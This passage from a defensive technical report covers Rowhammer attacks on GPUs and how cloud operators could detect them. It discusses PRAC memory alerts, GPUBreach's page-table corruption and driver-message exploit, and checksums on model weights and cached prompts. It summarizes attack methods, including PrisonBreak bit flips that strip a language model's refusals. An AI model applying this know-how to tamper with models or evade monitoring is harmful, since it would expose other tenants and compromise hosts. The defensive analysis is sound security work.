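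None of these figures comes from a GPU. Lin and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the delay, bandwidth and storage overheads of such defences on GPUs "remain unexplored". As a rough estimate, a bank's maximum activation rate would fall by about 8% if PRAC added the same 4 nanoseconds between activations on an A6000. Programs with irregular lookups could slow down by that much, but a model that streams its weights uses less than 5% of the maximum rate and would hardly slow down.

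GPUs might also lose little performance to the extra time PRAC takes to close a row. Kim and colleagues found that PRAC slows memory least when the controller closes rows soon after use, as the RTX 3070 Ti's controller already does. Storing a two-byte count for each two-kilobyte row would take up 0.1% of the memory, far less than ECC does.

### Turning an alert into an alarm

JEDEC describes PRAC's alert as a request for the system to pause traffic, and MITRE, a US non-profit research organization, describes it as a signal to the memory controller. It is unclear whether any vendor passes these alerts on to operators. If one did, the alerts' usefulness for detecting attacks would depend on how often harmless programs trigger them.

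RFM events would probably cause many false alarms, because they show that a bank is busy but not that a row is in danger. On an A6000, a model that streams its weights at full bandwidth causes only one or two activations per bank between refresh commands, so it might never reach the first threshold. Irregular lookups can cause about 30, which is more than GPUHammer does. The success of the fingerprinting attacks also suggests that ordinary programs often affect the counters, although the spy's own reads contributed to the delays.

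PRAC alerts would be much more specific. With an alert threshold of 5,000, the published attacks would produce roughly the following on an A6000:

| | GPUHammer | GPUThor at full intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Activations of an aggressor row per refresh window | 16,000 | 110,000 |
| Time to the first alert | 7 milliseconds | 1 millisecond |
| Alerts per second | 3,600 | 1,000 |

GPUHammer causes more alerts because its decoy rows also pass the threshold. In both cases, the first alert comes before the weakest known cell would flip. No other detector that researchers have tested on GPUs gives a signal this early.

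CPU simulations suggest that harmless programs would cause few alerts at this threshold. Kim and colleagues cite simulations in which the refreshes triggered by alerts had a negligible effect on the speed of ordinary CPU programs, even at a threshold of 1,024. However, many false alarms could still occur without noticeably slowing a program.

The number of alerts would also depend on when the chip resets its counts. A 14-gigabyte model occupies about 7 million rows, and each opens at least once per token. At 18 milliseconds per token, if the chip reset a count only after an alert, every row would reach 5,000 within 90 seconds, and the card would produce an average of about 76,000 alerts per second without any attack. To prevent this, the chip would have to reset each count when ordinary refreshes recharge the neighbouring rows. An operator would need to know that it does so before treating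 alerts as evidence of an attack.

To trace an alert to a customer, the operator would need to know when it occurred and preferably which row was involved. With time-slicing, the time may be enough, because an alert, unlike an ECC error, would occur during the attacker's own slice. If several customers' kernels ran at once, the driver would have to look up who owned the row. The driver should also record when memory changes owners, since a new owner might otherwise be blamed for a count the previous owner had built up.

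Operators should not share these records with customers, because an attacker could use them to find patterns that cause no alerts.

Until vendors export such events, an operator could try to measure RFM delays as the spy does. Nazaraliyev and colleagues monitored 64 banks on an RTX 4060 with a small kernel. The operator could run a similar kernel to look for banks that are blocked unusually often. It would have to run at the same time as the customers' kernels, so it would not work with time-slicing. It would also have RFM's problem with false alarms.

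### Why detect an attack that the memory can prevent?

If the memory always refreshes the endangered rows in time, hammering does no damage. The operator doesn't need to investigate alerts, decide which customer to remove or worry about a few false alarms. Prevention also works within milliseconds, faster than any person could respond. Lin and colleagues recommend both RFM and PRAC as principled defences for GPUs, and a card that prevents flips is a better choice than one that only reports hammering.

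This argument depends on the defence working, and TRR has already failed. PRAC has a better foundation because it counts every activation, but the chip still has to choose which rows to refresh first. *When Mitigations Backfire* cites studies that found designs with a simple first-in, first-out queue vulnerable to targeted attacks. *AutoPRAC* (Qu and Saileshwar, 2026) searches for such attacks automatically using model checkers, which are programs that systematically explore a design's possible states. Other designs have held up well so far. According to *Loaded Dice*, QPRAC and a design called MOAT give robust protection even if fewer than 100 activations can flip a bit.

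Even a defence that blocks every attack does not identify the attacker. A cloud company may own some cards with PRAC and many older ones without it. A customer who causes thousands of alerts per second on a protected card will do no harm there, but could then rent an older card, such as an A6000. If the company could see the alerts, it could keep that customer off the older cards or give them a card and host of their own.

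Alerts would help less against an attack that defeats the defence. If a weak queue causes the chip to refresh the wrong rows, the counts still rise and the alerts still appear. If an attack needs fewer activations than the threshold, as RowPress might, there may be no alert at all. The operator should also monitor ECC errors. Corrected errors that rise with one customer's alerts would suggest that the protection is failing, while a rise without alerts could come from a worn card or an attack that the counters miss.

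## GPUBreach: detecting corrupted page tables and the writes that follow

After flipping a bit in the GPU's page tables, an attacker uses it to read and write memory that belongs to others, and a monitor that missed the hammering might still detect this activity. When an attacker flips bits in a model's weights instead, the monitor has no unusual write to detect, because the attacker never writes to the weights.

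### How one flipped bit opens the memory

When a program reads or writes memory, the GPU uses the program's page table to translate the virtual address into a physical one. The driver sets up these tables. Each entry covers one page, which can be 4 kilobytes, 64 kilobytes or 2 megabytes, and contains the page's physical address and a few flags. One flag determines whether the address refers to the GPU's memory or the host computer's.

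The page table also isolates programs from each other. One customer's program cannot read another customer's data because none of its page table entries points to that data. But if bit *k* of the physical address in an entry flips, the entry points to a page 2^*k* bytes away. For example, a flip in bit 24 changes the address by 16 megabytes. The GPU has no second record to compare the entry with, so it uses the new address.

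Such a jump may give the attacker one page of somebody else's data. It does far more damage if the new page holds part of the attacker's own page table. The attacker can then rewrite entries to reach any address on the card, and can change the flag to direct the GPU to host memory.

A flip is useful for this only if it hits certain bits of a page table entry. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports 34 flips in six banks of an RTX A6000, nine of them in suitable positions. Hu and colleagues could use 9.2% of the flips in their GDDRHammer experiments.

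### What GPUBreach achieved

The GPUBreach team attacked an A6000 with ECC off. Once they had found a suitable weak cell, they needed 17 seconds on average to gain read and write access to all of the card's memory. The attack works while other customers use the card through time-slicing or Multi-Process Service. The team demonstrated three consequences.

The first was data theft. The team stole secret keys from cuPQC, NVIDIA's library for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. A key stays in GPU memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds, and they captured the complete key in 44 of 1,000 attempts. They also copied weights from a language-model server. This theft is easier to time because the weights stay in memory as long as the server runs.

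GPUBreach also altered the code that models use. Changing a single instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library of matrix calculations, reduced the accuracy of five image classifiers from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%. The models' running time changed by less than 7%. A checksum of the weights would not detect this attack, because the weights were intact. Screening GPU kernels before launch would not help either, since the attacker changes the code after it has loaded.

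Finally, the team gained administrator rights on the host computer, even though its IOMMU was on.

### Why the IOMMU did not stop it

The IOMMU limits a device's access to host memory. If it is off, a GPU with corrupted page tables can reach all of the host's memory. GDDRHammer and GeForge both depended on the IOMMU being off, according to a press report quoted by Schneier, and slides by Wan and colleagues also list GeForge's access to host memory under "Without IOMMU". Turning the IOMMU on stops most direct attacks of this kind but not GPUBreach, as BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer* explains.

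Even with the IOMMU on, the GPU can reach the buffers it shares with its driver to report faults and send messages. Normally only privileged parts of the GPU write to these buffers, and the driver used many of the values in them without checking them. Lin and colleagues found dozens of these unchecked uses in the driver's code. By altering the messages, they made the driver write to kernel memory that the GPU itself could not reach. The IOMMU did not block the attack because the GPU accessed only memory it was permitted to use.

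The flaws are in the driver and do not depend on the card. GPUBreach confirmed them in driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05. It observed no bit flips on a laptop RTX 3080 or an L4, but took over hosts with those cards by simulating the flip. Any other method of corrupting page tables on those cards would therefore put the host at risk too. GPUThor later used the same route to the host while ECC was enabled.

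### Signals at each stage

An operator could look for six signs of such an attack:

| Stage | Possible signal | Do current tools report it? |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Unusually large page tables | No |
| After the bit flip | An entry that differs from the driver's own record | Apparently not |
| Taking control of GPU memory | A customer's GPU kernel writes to page-table memory | Apparently not |
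| Reaching for host memory | The IOMMU blocks an access | Usually, in the system log |
| Attacking the driver | A message with impossible values | Apparently not |
| Afterwards | The GPU needs a reset | Yes, but often without a clear cause |

None of the attack papers measures how reliably these signals would reveal an attack or how often harmless programs would produce them.

### Unusually large page tables

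An ordinary program needs very little memory for its page tables. With 2-megabyte pages and 16 bytes per entry, page tables for all 48 gigabytes of an A6000 take up about 0.4 megabytes. Hu and colleagues found that a program using as much memory as possible needed less than 1 megabyte of page tables. Both their attack and GPUBreach create far more entries than an ordinary program needs, to get page tables into rows next to the attacker's data.

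Linux reports how much memory the CPU's page tables use, but Lin and colleagues note that NVIDIA's driver and programming tools provide no such figure for the GPU. The driver allocates the GPU's page tables, so NVIDIA could add this figure. Researchers have modified the open-source part of the driver to locate the tables, and an operator could probably modify it to count them.

The count would not prove an attack. Programs that use unified memory, in which the driver moves data between host and GPU as needed, can have smaller pages and therefore larger tables. With 4-kilobyte pages and 8 bytes per entry, tables for 48 gigabytes of memory would take 96 megabytes. The driver normally merges small pages into larger ones, so tables this large may be rare, but someone would have to measure this on real workloads.

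GPUBreach also keeps the card's memory almost full while it prepares. NVML reports memory use, but high use is a poor signal on a serving machine because serving software often reserves most of the memory.

### Comparing page tables with a trusted copy

The driver could detect corruption more reliably by keeping a copy of the page tables in host memory and regularly comparing it with the tables on the card. Any difference would show that something other than the driver had changed an entry. The comparison is exact, so it would not need a statistical threshold like ShadowScope's.

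The check should add little overhead. At 32 gigabytes per second, copying 0.4 megabytes to the host takes about 12 microseconds. Even 96 megabytes would take 3 milliseconds, or 0.3% of the time if the driver checked once a second. These estimates exclude the time needed to compare the entries and keep the copy up to date.

Natural memory faults would cause hardly any false alarms. Page tables of 0.4 megabytes take up about one part in 130,000 of the A6000's memory, so if a fleet had 1,000 random bit flips a year, one would hit a page table about every 130 years. Mistakes in the comparison are a more likely cause. With unified memory, the driver changes entries whenever it moves a page, so a check that ran during a change could find a difference when nothing was wrong. The driver could avoid this by briefly pausing updates or checking the entry again.

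A check every second might detect GPUBreach before it gained full control, because a corrupted entry might remain in the page table for several seconds. The first corrupted entry often points to memory that is useless to the attacker. Lin and colleagues succeeded in 44% of 50 attempts at this stage, so an attacker needs between two and three attempts on average. Even after a success, the attacker must do more before controlling the card's memory.

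The double-flip version of GPUThor by Lin and colleagues takes over the host in less than a millisecond, so a check every second would almost always come too late. The check would not provide a reliable record afterwards either, because an attacker who controls the host can change both the driver and its copy of the tables.

The GPU's fault messages, such as Xid 31, can't replace this comparison, because most flips lead to another valid location. Of the nine suitable flips in the GPUBreach paper, only one could have led beyond the end of a 48-gigabyte card. That flip moved a page by 32 gigabytes.

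### Writes to page-table memory

Once an attacker has access to a page table, their GPU kernel writes to it with ordinary instructions and normal-looking virtual addresses. To recognize the write as forbidden, a monitor would need its physical address and a list of where the driver keeps page tables.

The driver has that list, so it could regularly search for page-table entries that make such writes possible. No entry that a customer's program can use should point to page-table memory. The search would not need a complete copy of the tables, and an alarm would identify the customer whose table contained the entry. But the search would miss a corrupted entry that pointed to another customer's data, and it would have the same trouble with fast attacks.

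Blocking the write as it happens would require a check in the GPU's address-translation hardware. The hardware could refuse any write to page-table memory from a customer's kernel and report the attempt. Operators cannot add this check to existing cards.

### Signals on the host

A blocked access to host memory is a useful alarm because a working GPU should not access memory outside its permitted regions. Linux normally logs these blocked accesses and the device responsible, but only if the IOMMU is on. Driver bugs and configuration mistakes can also cause them, so the operator would still have to investigate. GDDRHammer's method would probably trigger this alarm when the IOMMU is on, but GPUBreach can avoid it by staying within the permitted buffers.

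Malformed messages could reveal GPUBreach. A correct GPU should never report a length greater than the space available for the message, so a driver that checked the length could treat such a value as a sign of an attack or a serious fault. Some of the affected code contains checks, but Lin and colleagues found that they work only in debug versions of the driver because NVIDIA removes them from the released versions.

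The attack also sends the driver an unusually large number of routine requests in a short time. A tracing tool on the host, such as one built on eBPF, could count these requests for each program. The signal is weak because a badly written program might do the same, and an attacker might find a method that needs fewer requests.

Host security software could also look for a process that gained administrator rights without using the normal system functions. This check would detect the result of the attack whatever route the attacker took. An attacker with full control could then disable the software, so it would have to send its alarm to another machine immediately.

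After GPUBreach has taken over the host, the channel between the GPU and its driver is damaged, and the card needs a reset. The operating system remains stable, so an operator might see only one broken GPU, reset it and leave the attacker in control. Most resets will have harmless causes, but if a customer's own GPU kernels were running just before an unexplained reset, the operator should be as suspicious of the host as after an uncorrectable error.

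### Checks that stop the attack

Several proposed defences would prevent the damage that these signals can only reveal:

| Defence | Protects other users' GPU data? | Protects the host? | What has to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication codes on page-table entries | Yes, from page-table attacks | Yes, from page-table attacks | Probably the GPU hardware |
| Page tables kept apart from customers' data | Mostly | Mostly | Driver |
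| Checks on messages from the GPU | No | Yes, from GPUBreach's method | Driver |
| IOMMU | No | Only from direct access | Host setting |

An authentication code is a short number calculated from a page table entry and a secret key, whereas ECC's check bits follow a fixed rule without a secret. The GPU would recalculate the code whenever it loaded the entry and refuse the entry if the codes differed. With an *n*-bit code, a corrupted entry would pass with a probability of about 1 in 2^*n*, or 1 in 4.3 billion for 32 bits. Lin and colleagues say that such codes can fully stop their exploit.

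The codes would also detect attacks very well. Even if each code had only 8 bits, an attacker would cause about 255 failed checks on average before a corrupted entry passed. If the GPU stopped the program at the first failed check and reported it, the attack would rarely get any further. An 8-byte code for every entry would add only about 0.2 megabytes to an A6000's ordinary page tables. The effect on speed is less certain. The GPU caches recently used translations and would not have to check them at every memory access, but programs that jump around in memory would need more checks.

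Keeping page tables away from customers' data would stop an attacker from hammering the rows next to them. NVIDIA's driver does this at first. GPUBreach found the initial page tables 64 to 128 megabytes away from user data, while Hu and colleagues found a gap of about 270 megabytes. This separation fails when a program needs more page tables than the first area can hold, because the driver then puts new ones among the data.

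The driver could instead reserve a fixed area for page tables and refuse requests that exceeded it. An area of 96 megabytes could map all of the A6000's memory even with the smallest pages, and would use 0.2% of that memory. Programs that map the same data many times might need more, in which case they would fail. The driver would also have to leave empty rows around the area and account for the irregular order of rows in the chip, as Hu and colleagues warn.

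Separation might not stop every attack. On ordinary computers, the PTHammer attack hammers memory through the processor's own page-table lookups, so the attacker needs no data next to the tables. Lin and colleagues consider this possible in theory on GPUs but harder, because GPU memory takes longer to respond.

GPUBreach also suggests restricting small pages, which would make the attack need 16 to 256 times as much memory, more than most cards have. But programs that rely on unified memory could wait up to 256 times as long when they access data across the connection between CPU and GPU. Switching off unified memory would block GPUBreach but make some programs unusable. GDDRHammer worked with ordinary 2-megabyte pages, so neither restriction would reliably stop page-table attacks in general.

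Checking messages in the driver is the most practical way to protect the host from GPUBreach. The driver would copy each message to memory that the GPU cannot reach, then check every length and position before using it. Copying first prevents an attacker from changing a value between the check and its use. The checks need no new hardware, and the driver could log each rejected message, giving operators an alert they currently lack. The checks would not protect the data or models of other customers on the card.

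### NVIDIA's response so far

The GPUBreach team reported its findings to NVIDIA on 11 November 2025 and later to Google, AWS and Microsoft. Google paid a $600 reward. NVIDIA replied that it might update its Rowhammer security notice. According to TNW, NVIDIA published a new notice on 21 August 2026, but that notice concerns GPUThor. OSG reports that it has no CVE number (the standard identifier for a publicly known security flaw).

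A driver update cannot remove the weakness in the memory, but it could add the missing checks on messages. NVIDIA does not appear to have announced such an update for GPUBreach. At the end of August 2026, NVIDIA had not credited the GPUBreach team with any CVE on its page thanking people who report security flaws. This is weak evidence that the flaws remain, since NVIDIA may have fixed them without a public credit.

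Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24193* (2026) describes a similar type of flaw in NVIDIA's display driver, which lets an attacker write outside the intended memory and possibly gain higher privileges. The May 2026 entry does not mention GPUBreach or Rowhammer, so an operator should install the update but not assume that it blocks this attack.

The GPUBreach team has published its code, so operators can test on an isolated machine whether a new driver still accepts the altered messages, and researchers can measure how well the proposed signals work. Attackers can use the code too, so operators who serve models on vulnerable cards shouldn't wait for those measurements before following NVIDIA's advice on ECC, the IOMMU and GPU sharing.

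## Checking model weights while the model is being served

Checksums can detect bit flips in a model's weights whatever hammering pattern caused them, but only after the flips have happened. Their value therefore depends on how much harm the altered model causes before the next check.

### One flipped bit in a 16-bit weight

In the GPUHammer experiments, Lin and colleagues attacked five image classifiers with 16-bit weights on an RTX A6000. They made 50 attempts on each classifier, each time with a different weight in the weak memory cell, and reported the worst result:

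| Classifier | Accuracy before | After a flip in the top exponent bit | After a flip in a low-order bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 56.64% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 72.20% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.02% | 80.24% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 77.20% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 69.84% |

Random guessing among the 1,000 image categories would give 0.1% accuracy. With one of the weak cells, eight of the attacker's 50 attempts were enough to reduce the average accuracy by over 99%.

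The position of the bit matters so much because of how computers store these numbers. A 16-bit weight has one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten mantissa bits. If the exponent bits form the number *e* and the mantissa bits the number *m*, the value is

± 2^(*e* − 15) × (1 + *m*/1024).

The weight −0.1094, for example, is −1.75 × 2^−4, and its exponent bits are 01011, or 11 in decimal. If the top exponent bit flips, they become 11011, or 27, and the weight becomes −1.75 × 2^12 = −7,168. That is 65,536 times as large, and it dominates the other values in the layer. A flip in the seventh-lowest mantissa bit, one of the bits Lin and colleagues tested, would only change the weight to −0.1133. Nearly all weights are smaller than 2 in magnitude, so their top exponent bit is 0, and a memory cell that flips this bit from 0 to 1 is dangerous to almost any weight stored there.

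Searching for abnormally large weights can miss harmful bit flips, because a flip can do damage without creating such a weight. For example, a weight of −1.75 × 2^−12, or about −0.0004, has exponent bits 00011. Flipping the second-highest exponent bit changes it to −0.1094, which is 256 times as large but still an ordinary value. *SBFA* (2025) describes an attack that reduces language models almost to random guessing with one flip, while keeping the changed weight within the normal range for its layer.

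### PrisonBreak

Some attacks leave most of a model's abilities intact. Coalson, Woo and colleagues (*PrisonBreak*, 2024) searched for bit flips that stop a language model from refusing harmful requests. They simulated 5 to 25 flips in each of ten open models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights. The altered models complied with 80% to 98% of 159 harmful test requests, while their accuracy on ordinary benchmarks fell by an average of only 2.3 percentage points.

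The team then flipped real bits on an A6000. They changed between 19 and 25 weights in each of five models, which then complied with 69% to 91% of the harmful requests. Accuracy fell by 3.3 points on average and by 6 points in the worst case. The attack needed only two weak memory cells. Between flips, the system moved the model out of GPU memory and back, so the same cells could damage different weights. Moving a model this way preserves the damage, and only a clean copy removes it.

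A 3.3-point drop in accuracy is hard to notice by monitoring the quality of answers. If accuracy is normally 62%, the accuracy measured on *n* questions has a standard error of √(0.62 × 0.38 / *n*), or 1.5 points for 1,000 questions. To catch 90% of such drops with one false alarm per 1,000 tests, the operator would need about 4,000 questions with known answers. Customers' questions would not help, because the operator does not know the right answers.

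A test of refusals would work much better against this attack. Suppose an operator sends ten harmful requests that the clean model always refuses. If the altered model complies with each one 69% of the time, independently, it would refuse all ten only about eight times in a million. But other attacks have different goals. *BitHydra* (2025) describes bit flips that make models give extremely long answers, which an operator could notice by measuring answer length, and *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes attacks on AI agents. The operator would have to guess the attacker's goal to choose the right test, whereas checking the weights covers all of these attacks.

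### One pass over 40 gigabytes

The most direct check covers every weight. The server keeps a separate checksum for each block of weights and recalculates every checksum at regular intervals.

For a model with 40 gigabytes of weights on an A6000, one pass takes

40 GB / 768 GB per second ≈ 52 milliseconds.

If the GPU can calculate checksums as fast as the memory delivers data, a check every minute would use about 0.1% of the GPU's time, and a check every second about 5%. That speed is realistic for simple checksums but probably not for a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256.

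More frequent checks shorten the time during which a damaged model keeps answering. Suppose the server handles 16 conversations at once, each answer has 300 tokens, and generating one token for all 16 takes 52 milliseconds. An answer then takes about 16 seconds, and the server finishes roughly one per second. If a flip occurs at a random moment between two checks, the averages are as follows:

| Time between checks | Share of GPU time | Time until the next check | Answers affected |
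|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.001% | 30 minutes | About 1,900 |
| 1 minute | 0.1% | 30 seconds | About 47 |
| 10 seconds | 0.5% | 5 seconds | About 21 |
| 1 second | 5% | 0.5 seconds | About 17 |

Checking every second instead of every ten seconds protects only a few more answers, because 16 are already in progress when the bit flips. The operator could hold back each answer until the weights pass the next check, but chat services usually show the text as the model generates it. A check every minute seems a reasonable compromise for a chatbot. After an alarm, the operator can mark all answers generated since the last successful check as unreliable.

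A check every minute might also interrupt an attack that needs many flips. Lin and colleagues needed about 30 minutes for 50 attempts, or 36 seconds each. At that pace, the 19 to 25 flips in the real PrisonBreak attacks would take 11 to 15 minutes, and the operator would get an alarm after the first one or two flips. An early alarm matters because the damage builds up gradually. In a simulated attack on Llama 2 7B, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose from 1% to 63% after ten flips, and to 87% after 25.

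The type of checksum matters if the attacker knows about it. With a simple sum, two flips in the same bit position cancel out if one goes from 0 to 1 and the other from 1 to 0. The operator can prevent this by multiplying each stored number *w*_i by a secret random number *r*_i before adding them up:

*S* = Σ *r*_i *w*_i mod *p*,

where *p* is a large prime. If the attacker changes the numbers by amounts *d*_i, the checksum stays the same only if Σ *r*_i *d*_i is a multiple of *p*. For any given set of changes, the probability of this is 1 in *p*, or about one in two quintillion if *p* is close to 2^61.

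With ECC on, a mismatch would point to an error that ECC had missed, such as GPUThor's silent corruption.

The mismatched block shows roughly where the damage is, and a comparison with a clean copy shows exactly which bits changed. One flipped low-order bit could easily be an ordinary memory fault, but such faults would be very unlikely to flip twenty exponent bits spread over many layers. Copying 40 gigabytes of clean weights from the host takes just over a second at 32 gigabytes per second. Loading them onto a different card would be safest, because the weak cell remains in the original card and the attacker could flip it again.

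### RADAR and NeuroPots

Before GPU attacks existed, researchers developed cheaper checks for small image classifiers. Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, built the check into the model's normal work, so that the processor verifies the weights as it loads them for a calculation. RADAR takes groups of 8-bit weights from scattered places in a layer, changes the signs of some of them according to a secret key, and adds them up. From the sum *M*, it stores only two bits:

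⌊*M*/128⌋ mod 2 and ⌊*M*/256⌋ mod 2.

A flip in the top bit of an 8-bit weight changes the sum by 128, so an odd number of such flips always changes the first stored bit. Two flips that move the sum in the same direction change it by 256, which changes the second stored bit, but two that move it in opposite directions cancel out. The secret key and the scattered groups make it hard for an attacker to arrange flips that cancel.

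On the classifier ResNet-18, RADAR detected an average of 9.6 out of 10 bit flips that an attack algorithm had chosen. It made the model 1.8% slower, compared with about 10% for CRC, a standard checksum. RADAR slowed the much smaller ResNet-20 by 5.3%. These times come from a simulated Arm processor, so they may not apply to a GPU.

An attacker can also avoid the top bit by flipping the second-highest bit instead. On ResNet-20, about 30 of these flips did as much damage as ten in the top bit. Storing a third bit covers this case. The weakness would be more serious for language models, because 64% of the flips that Coalson and colleagues selected in their simulations were in the second-highest exponent bit.

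*NeuroPots* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2023) reduces the work by luring the attacker to a few weights and using a checksum to check only those. It amplifies the output of selected "honey neurons" so that, to an algorithm searching for damaging bit flips, the weights leading out of these neurons appear especially sensitive.

NeuroPots detected every attack in tests of seven attack methods on six models. It slowed the models by 1.1% to 9.7% and reduced their accuracy by up to about two percentage points. An attacker who knows where the honey neurons are can avoid them. Against such an attacker, an extended version of NeuroPots raised the number of bit flips needed on ResNet-20 from 14 to between 82 and 243.

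The larger problem is that NeuroPots is designed for attackers who choose the most sensitive weights, but GPUHammer hit weights at random. If honey neurons protect 1% of the weights, a random flip has a 99% chance of hitting an unprotected weight.

Protecting only the most sensitive bits does not seem to work for language models either. *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* tested an idealized defence that made the 50 to 100 most critical bits impossible to flip, and the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Checking all the weights takes only 52 milliseconds, so an operator has little reason to leave any out.

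### Testing a language model with a fixed text

*LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) checks a language model by running it on a fixed text. The server has the model generate one token and compares the numbers from the model's final layer with a stored reference. The same weights and text should always produce exactly the same numbers, so any difference raises an alarm.

The team flipped one random bit at a time, 500,000 times per model, in ten language models with between 1 and 30 billion weights. A longer test text detects more flips but takes more time:

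| Length of test text | Single flips detected | Slowdown with a test after every prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 8% to 48% | 0.3% to 0.7% |
| 200 tokens | 91% to 99.8% | 1% to 7.7% |
| 1,000 tokens | 97% to 99.9% | 3.5% to 29% |

The LM-Fix abstract gives a detection rate of more than 94%, but the rate was lower for five of the ten models with 200 tokens. This may not matter much, because the missed flips were mostly in low-order bits and did not noticeably affect how well the models predicted text. LM-Fix also detected every PrisonBreak attack it was tested on, with 5 to 25 flips, but these tests used only one model, with 3 billion weights.

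For a model with 40 gigabytes of weights, LM-Fix has no clear speed advantage over a checksum, because the GPU must read nearly all the weights to generate even one token, which takes the same 52 milliseconds. A checksum also would not miss any single flip. The main advantage of LM-Fix is that it tests the GPU code and the calculations as well as the weights, so it would probably have revealed the altered matrix code in GPUBreach.

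However, the test text can reveal a bit flip only if the model uses the damaged weights to process it. Many recent language models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts, so the test would miss a flip in an expert that the text never reaches.

LM-Fix could also raise false alarms, because a GPU may round numbers differently when it processes other requests in the same batch. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, found that changing the batch altered 11% of a model's answers to programming problems without any bit flip. The operator should therefore run the test in its own batch and record a new reference after every software update. LM-Fix's results do not appear to include a false-positive rate. If 1,000 GPUs ran the test every minute and one test in 100,000 failed for harmless reasons, the operator would get about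 14 false alarms a day. For each one, a full checksum could show in a fraction of a second that the weights had not changed.

Tahmasivand and colleagues suggest that longer intervals between tests are also safe because hammering is slow, citing the 30 hours per memory bank that GPUHammer needed. GPUThor has since reduced the search for a usable flip to about 20 seconds, so this argument no longer holds. The operator should choose the interval based on how many wrong answers they can accept.

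LM-Fix can also use stored extra data to repair up to 50 damaged weights per layer, which is over 100 times faster than reloading the whole model from a disk or a remote server. The extra data take up 1.9% to 5% of the model's memory, or 0.8 to 2 gigabytes for a 40-gigabyte model. Fast repair could be useful on small devices with slow connections, but a server that keeps a clean copy of the model in host memory gains much less from it.

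### Adapters and other legitimate changes

Operators sometimes change a model's weights on purpose, commonly with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that specializes the model for one customer or task. Some serving programs keep adapters separate, while others add them to the main weights, which changes the checksums of many blocks.

If 1,000 GPUs each merged an adapter into the main weights ten times a day without updating the checker's reference values, the operator would get 10,000 false alarms a day. Keeping adapters separate from the main weights, with their own checksums, avoids most of these alarms. When the main weights must change, the program that loads the adapter should pause the checker and give it new reference values.

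The reference values must come from trusted files. If the server calculated them from the weights already in GPU memory, any bit that had flipped earlier would become part of the reference, and the checker would never report it.

Removing a merged adapter can also cause a false alarm. The GPU rounds the weights when it adds the adapter and again when it subtracts it, so their last bits may differ from those of the original weights. Reloading the originals avoids this.

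### Cached conversations

A checksum of the weights does not cover the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far. Most of the cache changes too quickly to check in the same way, but some parts stay the same for hours. For example, vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, stores the cache in blocks of 16 tokens. Requests that begin with the same system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) share one copy of that prompt's blocks.

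In *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) used software to flip bits in shared KV-cache blocks. Flips in 13 of the 16 bit positions in a number changed many of the answers but almost always left them coherent. The effect did not fade over the next 100 requests.

In their follow-up study, Yamamoto and Matsuura measured how often a correct answer became wrong. After a flip in the highest mantissa bit, the results were:

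| Task | Correct answers that changed | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 13% | 0.3% |
| Trivia | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 64% | 3.8% |

The wrong answers looked like a model's ordinary mistakes, so monitoring the output would hardly help. A single flip could also cause many of them. At one large provider, requests reused system-prompt blocks for up to 20 hours. A server that finished one answer per second would produce 72,000 answers in that time, and at the rate for multiple-choice questions, about 2,700 would be wrong because of the flip.

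Yamamoto and Matsuura propose a checksum for each shared block, which the server verifies before every use of the block. This method detected all 120 bit flips in their test and raised no false alarms in 3,000 requests without flips. The slowdown was too small to measure, but they tested one request at a time on a machine whose CPU and GPU share memory. On a separate graphics card, their method would have to copy every block to the host. A system prompt of 2,000 tokens would require copying about 295 megabytes, which takes 9 milliseconds at 32 gigabytes per second. Calculating the checksums on the card could take as little as 0.4 milliseconds.

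A flip just after a check can still affect one batch of answers before the next check catches it.

Nobody has yet hammered such a long-lived block on a real GPU. vLLM's developers declined a patch with the checksums because they considered the attack implausible in current deployments. I still expect an operator with a popular system prompt and untrusted customers on the same card to find the check worthwhile, because it seems to add little overhead.

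### Calculations, GPU code and the checker itself

Other intermediate results exist too briefly for a stored checksum, but a server can check the calculation that produces them. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) describes this for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's work. If *Y* = *A* × *W*, where *A* contains the inputs and *W* the weights, then

sum of the rows of *Y* = (sum of the rows of *A*) × *W*.

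If the two sides differ by more than normal rounding error, something went wrong during the multiplication. But if a weight in *W* had already changed, both sides would contain the same error and still agree, so this check can supplement a checksum of the weights but not replace it.

Checking every multiplication would require extra memory reads and changes to many GPU kernels, so *Not All Errors Are Equal* protects only selected multiplications. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) tests a method on an H100 that is meant to correct multiplication errors as well as detect them. It applies to models that calculate with integers, where a small error cannot be mistaken for rounding.

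An attacker can also change the GPU code instead of the weights, as GPUBreach did. *BitShield* similarly argues that defences designed around weights are not enough for models compiled into standalone programs. Code should not change while it runs either, so the driver could verify it with checksums in the same way.

The checker is safe from an attacker who can flip only a few bits, because forging a checksum would require the secret key. But an attacker who controls the page tables could alter the checker's code or restore the correct weights just before each check. Storing the reference values on the host and checking at random times would make this harder, but GPUBreach can also take over the host. A separate machine could therefore send test prompts through the interface that customers use. The attacker would have trouble telling these prompts apart from real requests, though the operator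 would have to allow for small changes in the answers caused by other requests in the same batch.
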